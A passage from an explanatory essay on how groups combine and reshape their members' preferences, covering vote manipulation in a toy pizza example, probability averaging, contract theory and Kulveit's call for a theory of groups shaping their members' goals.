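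The escape is open to manipulation. If Bob cares most about not ordering, he can falsely vote that the pizzeria is closed, and the group will then cook. Ngo wants coalitions to avoid this kind of weakness. Probabilities help with the inconsistency. If each friend is certain of their own answers, averaging gives a probability of 2/3 that the pizzeria is open, 2/3 that they can afford it, and 1/3 that both are true, which is consistent. A prediction market would also reward traders for removing contradictions, but it needs an event that eventually settles the bets, and many disagreements about values have no such event.

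### Influence from the whole to its parts

In Kulveit's view, game theory describes agents on one level, and social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, describes how members influence the group. In markets, influence runs in both directions, since traders set prices and prices change what traders do, but buying and selling is a narrow way to interact. He thinks a good account of how a group shapes its members' goals is missing.

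An economist could reply that the tools already exist. Contract theory explains how a company designs pay so that employees serve its interests, and economists have modelled parents who spend effort shaping their children's tastes. A company that wants loyal staff could be modelled as a player with a "train" action that changes its employees' utility functions at a cost.

This works if the player is a manager or an owner, but less well if it is the company, because a company acts only through its people. Once Alice and Bob have both voted, the pair has nothing left to choose, so a game with Alice, Bob and the pair as three independent players would count the same choices twice. Cartesian frames avoid this by describing the pair and its members with alternative divisions of one world into agent and environment, but they leave out goals. Harsanyi's theorem includes goals but takes them as fixed,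 so a cult that has given its utility function to every member satisfies all the premises without any conflict.

Existing theory does have a gap, but a narrower one than Kulveit suggests. It can describe how one agent changes another's goals, and how members' goals combine into a group's. It has no agreed way to model both together when a group changes the goals of its own members. It also has no agreed way to judge whether the change was good for them, since the answer may depend on whether it is judged by their old preferences or their new ones. Kulveit calls his search for such a theory a "moonshot" and has not produced one. The case for it would be much stronger if someone showed that modelling the individual members of a company, cult or AI system leads to a wrong prediction about the whole.
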